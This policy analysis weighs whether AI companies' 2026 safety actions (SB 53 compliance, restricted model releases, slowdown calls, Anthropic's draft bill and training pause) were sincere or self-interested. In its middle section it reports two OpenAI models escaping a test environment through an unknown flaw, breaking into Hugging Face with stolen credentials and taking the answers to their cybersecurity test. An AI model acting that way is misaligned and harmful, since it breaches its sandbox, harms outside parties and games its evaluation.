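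The clearest effect of SB 53 so far is new paperwork. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Zhu, the framework was in its fourth version by July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the framework's list of changes against the earlier versions. There is little public evidence that either SB 53 or the EU code has changed a company's decision about a particular model.

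The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and was relying on substitute tests and expert judgement.

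California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. The dispute shows why vague wording helps a company once a promise is enforceable. Outsiders can argue about what OpenAI's framework says, but they can't easily check how its model behaved in internal tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

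The law also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. State officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

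A responsible developer would have disclosed the incident. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to disclose it, because a victim outside the company could have made the story public. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures may be better evidence of good faith, but OpenAI's earlier disclosure had made such an admission less embarrassing, and staying silent would have looked worse if the facts came out later.

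In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. OpenAI wanted companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the proposal might prevent disasters and create a "moat" that protected OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

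Under the present law's terms, the proposal would do little to keep out smaller competitors, because only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. It would do more to make OpenAI's large rivals pay for precautions that OpenAI was already taking. A responsible developer would also want its rivals to follow such a rule, so the request reveals little about OpenAI's motives. It would reveal more if OpenAI kept supporting the rule when one of its own new models failed to meet it.

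## Restricted releases and calls for a slowdown in 2026

OpenAI's request for a stricter California law was one of many cautious steps that AI companies took in 2026. They also limited who could use new models, took models off sale and called for the whole industry to slow down. A responsible developer might have done all of this, but the government forced some of them and others required no sacrifice from the companies.

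### Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give a group of large technology and security firms a preview of its most advanced model, Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year and wanted these firms to strengthen their defences first. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic described Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic released models of this class to the general public in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

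The government probably did not cause this restriction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the April announcement as the event that led the Trump administration to police new models, so Anthropic's decision came first. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, since victims of an attack could have sued a company that knew what its model could do.

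Scarce computing power is a less convincing explanation. A company short of chips gives up less by serving only a few customers. But it could instead have limited demand by charging a very high price, and it would have had little reason to offer so much free use.

Anthropic gained publicity from the announcement. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, thought it fell between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that Mythos was useful but not magical. Publicity explains the announcement better than the delay in general release, because Anthropic already had wide attention in April and still waited until June.

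*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement in October that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and, by waiting, "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was defending the company against a critic, so he had reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Even so, holding back Mythos is stronger evidence for the responsible-developer model than holding back the first Claude, because by 2026 the value of a leading model was widely understood.

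The restricted release of Mythos is evidence against the view that companies care only about money, but not against every incentive model. In the 2013 race model, a leader can give up lead time for safety without losing the race, and Anthropic seems to have given up about four months of a lead that lasted several months.

### Models the government held back

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved companies and Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including one that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. On 12 June Anthropic cut off access to both models because the administration had placed export controls on them. According to Masnick, a jailbreak prompted the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

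This episode reveals almost nothing about Anthropic's restraint, because the company was obeying an order. Amazon's part is more surprising, because an analyst who looked only at its shareholding would have expected it to warn only Anthropic.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials next judged the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay the full launch and offer the model in restricted tiers. Nobody outside the company can tell what it would have done without the government's request. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so agreeing to a slower launch was the safer business choice even if it saw no danger in the model. For the same reason, any restricted release after 12 June is weaker evidence of a company's own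 caution than the restricted release of Mythos was in April.

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Possible cause | Mythos, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own choice | Main cause | None | Unclear |
| Government pressure | Little | Decisive | Probably decisive |
| Liability | Possible | Penalties for defying the controls | Possible |
| Scarce computing power | Possible, but a poor fit | No | Possible |
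| Publicity | Large benefit | Mixed | Small benefit |

Limiting customers' access did not prevent the summer's worst incident, in which two models broke into Hugging Face in July from inside OpenAI's own test environment. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research model. They found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

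Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also shut down the research model and restricted its researchers' access to it. A responsible developer would have taken these steps, but so would a company afraid of a second break-in. Some outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company has promised to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the incident crossed that threshold.

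### The employees' letter

On 4 June, eight days before the export controls, Anthropic called for a way for companies and governments to slow or pause frontier AI development together. Quartz (2026) reports that the company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its systems. Scientific American called the warning "technically important and politically fraught", since Anthropic was a front-runner in the race it wanted to slow.

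Employees of several companies made a similar appeal on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) later reported a total of 1,324. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now.

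Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the letter, so the letter was not a revolt against management. The company also agreed, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Both models predict this support. Clymer's Magma would seek agreements with its rivals, and a company following its incentives would welcome a chance to look responsible without giving anything up, a week after an embarrassing break-in. The signatures are therefore weak evidence for either model over the other. They show that people at competing companies recognised the problem Askell and colleagues had described, that no company wants to be careful if its rivals are not.

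### Amodei's September plan and the lawsuit

In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown himself. Under the plan, which he summarises in his November essay, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

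Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their support did not require them to give anything up at first. Musk's support is the least expected, given his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the leader of a company that is behind has an obvious reason to want those ahead to slow down.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said companies did not need to wait for one to work on safety.

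The suit gives some support to the claim that companies need a law to slow down together. If two chief executives privately agree to delay their next models, a court may treat them much like executives who agree to raise prices. A legal requirement to delay would carry less of that risk. But a company can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and that law does not stop it from slowing down alone.

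### The draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying in Congress was less ambitious than Amodei's essay. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
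- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- The federal law would override some state AI laws.

The list did not include recursive self-improvement, the danger Anthropic had warned about in June. A danger that built up over several years would also not easily count as imminent.

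Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He thought the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under current law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would override so much state law.

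Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He said that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay, were too new (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The essay was only a month old, so this is a fair explanation for the missing speed limits, but it does not explain why the company wanted to override state laws. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

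The draft is the best evidence for the incentive model among the companies' actions in 2026. In it, Anthropic asked for less than its chief executive was asking for in public, and the company did not expect the public to read it.

### The November proposals

On 30 November Amodei proposed a stricter law. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo independent tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also let the government hold back training when safeguards were not ready, and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one.

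Amodei also rejected the most criticised part of the October draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas". Amodei added that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

A company that cared only about its costs would not volunteer for that. But Anthropic changed its position after a public backlash, and Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, so the chance of overriding state laws on easy terms was probably shrinking anyway. The change fits Shlegeris's idea of limited political will, in which outsiders can push a company further than it would go on its own.

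In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the proposals' reception outside Anthropic as chilly. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Axios that the proposals were "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

Amodei announced several voluntary measures with the proposals. The largest was to delay pretraining the next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research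 to improve later ones, a fraction of the wait Amodei wanted the law to require.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the pause slowed Anthropic's work. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use its chips for the later stages of training in the meantime. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with how Anthropic used its chips afterwards.

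Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, especially as rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend. Still, the rise suggests that a company can delay a release for six weeks without alarming its shareholders, which makes future delays a little easier to predict.

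The calls for a slowdown did not slow public releases that autumn. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis said the company's pace was accelerating. OpenAI had made an exception in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's training delay would not affect its releases until 2027, because companies launch models months after they start training them.

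### A forecast about cheap promises

These events closely fit a forecast that someone posted on an online forum in early 2026. The poster predicted that AI companies would talk about responsibility, support regulation and say they wanted to pause "as long as it's cheap", but would bend or drop a safety measure "every time" it came into real conflict with their power or progress.

The author wrote the post before the Mythos announcement, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still arguing about military uses of Claude. Much of it explains earlier examples, such as the Superalignment team and Anthropic's RSP, but for events from April onwards it is a prediction.

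Testing the prediction requires a measure of what companies give up. A commenter under the post suggested a good one, lost time, arguing that companies care more about losing time than computing power. Researchers who build models will tolerate a safety team that uses 5 per cent of the chips, but they hate it when a safety review delays their launch.

| Action | Time given up | Fits the forecast? |
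|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None | Yes |
| Support for the September call | None | Yes |
| Draft bill, October | None | Yes |
| Limited release of Mythos | About four months of general sales | No |
| Training delay, November | At least six weeks, if the chips would otherwise have been pretraining | Probably not |

The forecast was right about what companies say but too sweeping about what they do. Its author could reply that Mythos and the training delay brought good publicity, and the post excludes sacrifices that "predictably" help the company. That exclusion makes the forecast much harder to refute, because almost any sacrifice the public admires will help a company's reputation. A fair test would require someone to say in advance that the publicity would be worth more than the lost time.

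The author expected that either Anthropic would eventually give in to the Pentagon or the government would destroy it, but named two results that would improve their opinion of the company. Anthropic could keep the partnership on its existing terms, without the Pentagon wearing it down later, or it could lose the partnership at great cost and still remain at the frontier. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then designated it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic went on to make some of the best models in the world and went public in November. This is close to the second result, although its later success makes it debatable whether the cost was great.

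### Sincere, self-interested or both

The case for self-interest starts with Anthropic's place among the leading companies, since a rule that slowed everyone equally would protect its lead. Audits and evaluators also cost roughly the same for a company of any size. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 per cent of the $65 billion in annual revenue Anthropic was heading for in August, but 5 per cent of revenue for a company with $1 billion.

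Anthropic has also asked for rules aimed at its competitors. Willison notes that the company did not sign a July letter in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amodei called instead for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers), which rivals can use to catch up cheaply. Anthropic also kept expanding. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom Amodei answered in October, listed nine complaints. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that they included computing deals worth $500 billion and Claude's growing share of the company's research.

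A company's call for a slowdown could be sincere, because a careful company may want a binding rule precisely because it cannot follow the rule alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and 60 per cent when anyone else does, Anthropic would appear to worsen the odds by stopping alone.

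The calculation is incomplete because Anthropic might not win and its presence makes others hurry. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race adds only 20 ÷ 3, or about 7 percentage points. If competition from Anthropic lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by more than that, the company should leave the race. A binding rule would help in either case, so someone who made this calculation honestly would campaign for one.

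The two motives can exist in the same company and even in the same person. But they lead to different behaviour in a few situations that outsiders may soon be able to observe:

- **A rival takes the lead before January.** CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published the day before the delay became public, expected Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety when it mattered most. If Anthropic extended the delay after losing its lead because its security was still too weak, commercial interest would be a poor explanation. If it resumed on time with the same weaknesses, the delay would look like publicity.
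- **Congress drafts the waiting period.** Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on day 0, a rival matches it on day 45, and the wait is 75 days. If both must wait, Anthropic can use its model for research on day 75 and the rival on day 120, so the lead survives. If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, the rival can start on day 45, a month before Anthropic. Support for the first version fits either motive. Support for the second would go against Anthropic's commercial interest.
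- **Another confidential draft leaks.** If Anthropic is sincere, the text that its lobbyists give to Congress should keep companies open to lawsuits and let states pass stricter laws, as Amodei proposed in public.
- **The government uses the new power against Anthropic.** A company that wanted the rule only for its rivals would challenge the first order to stop training one of its own models, unless the evidence behind the order was plainly wrong.
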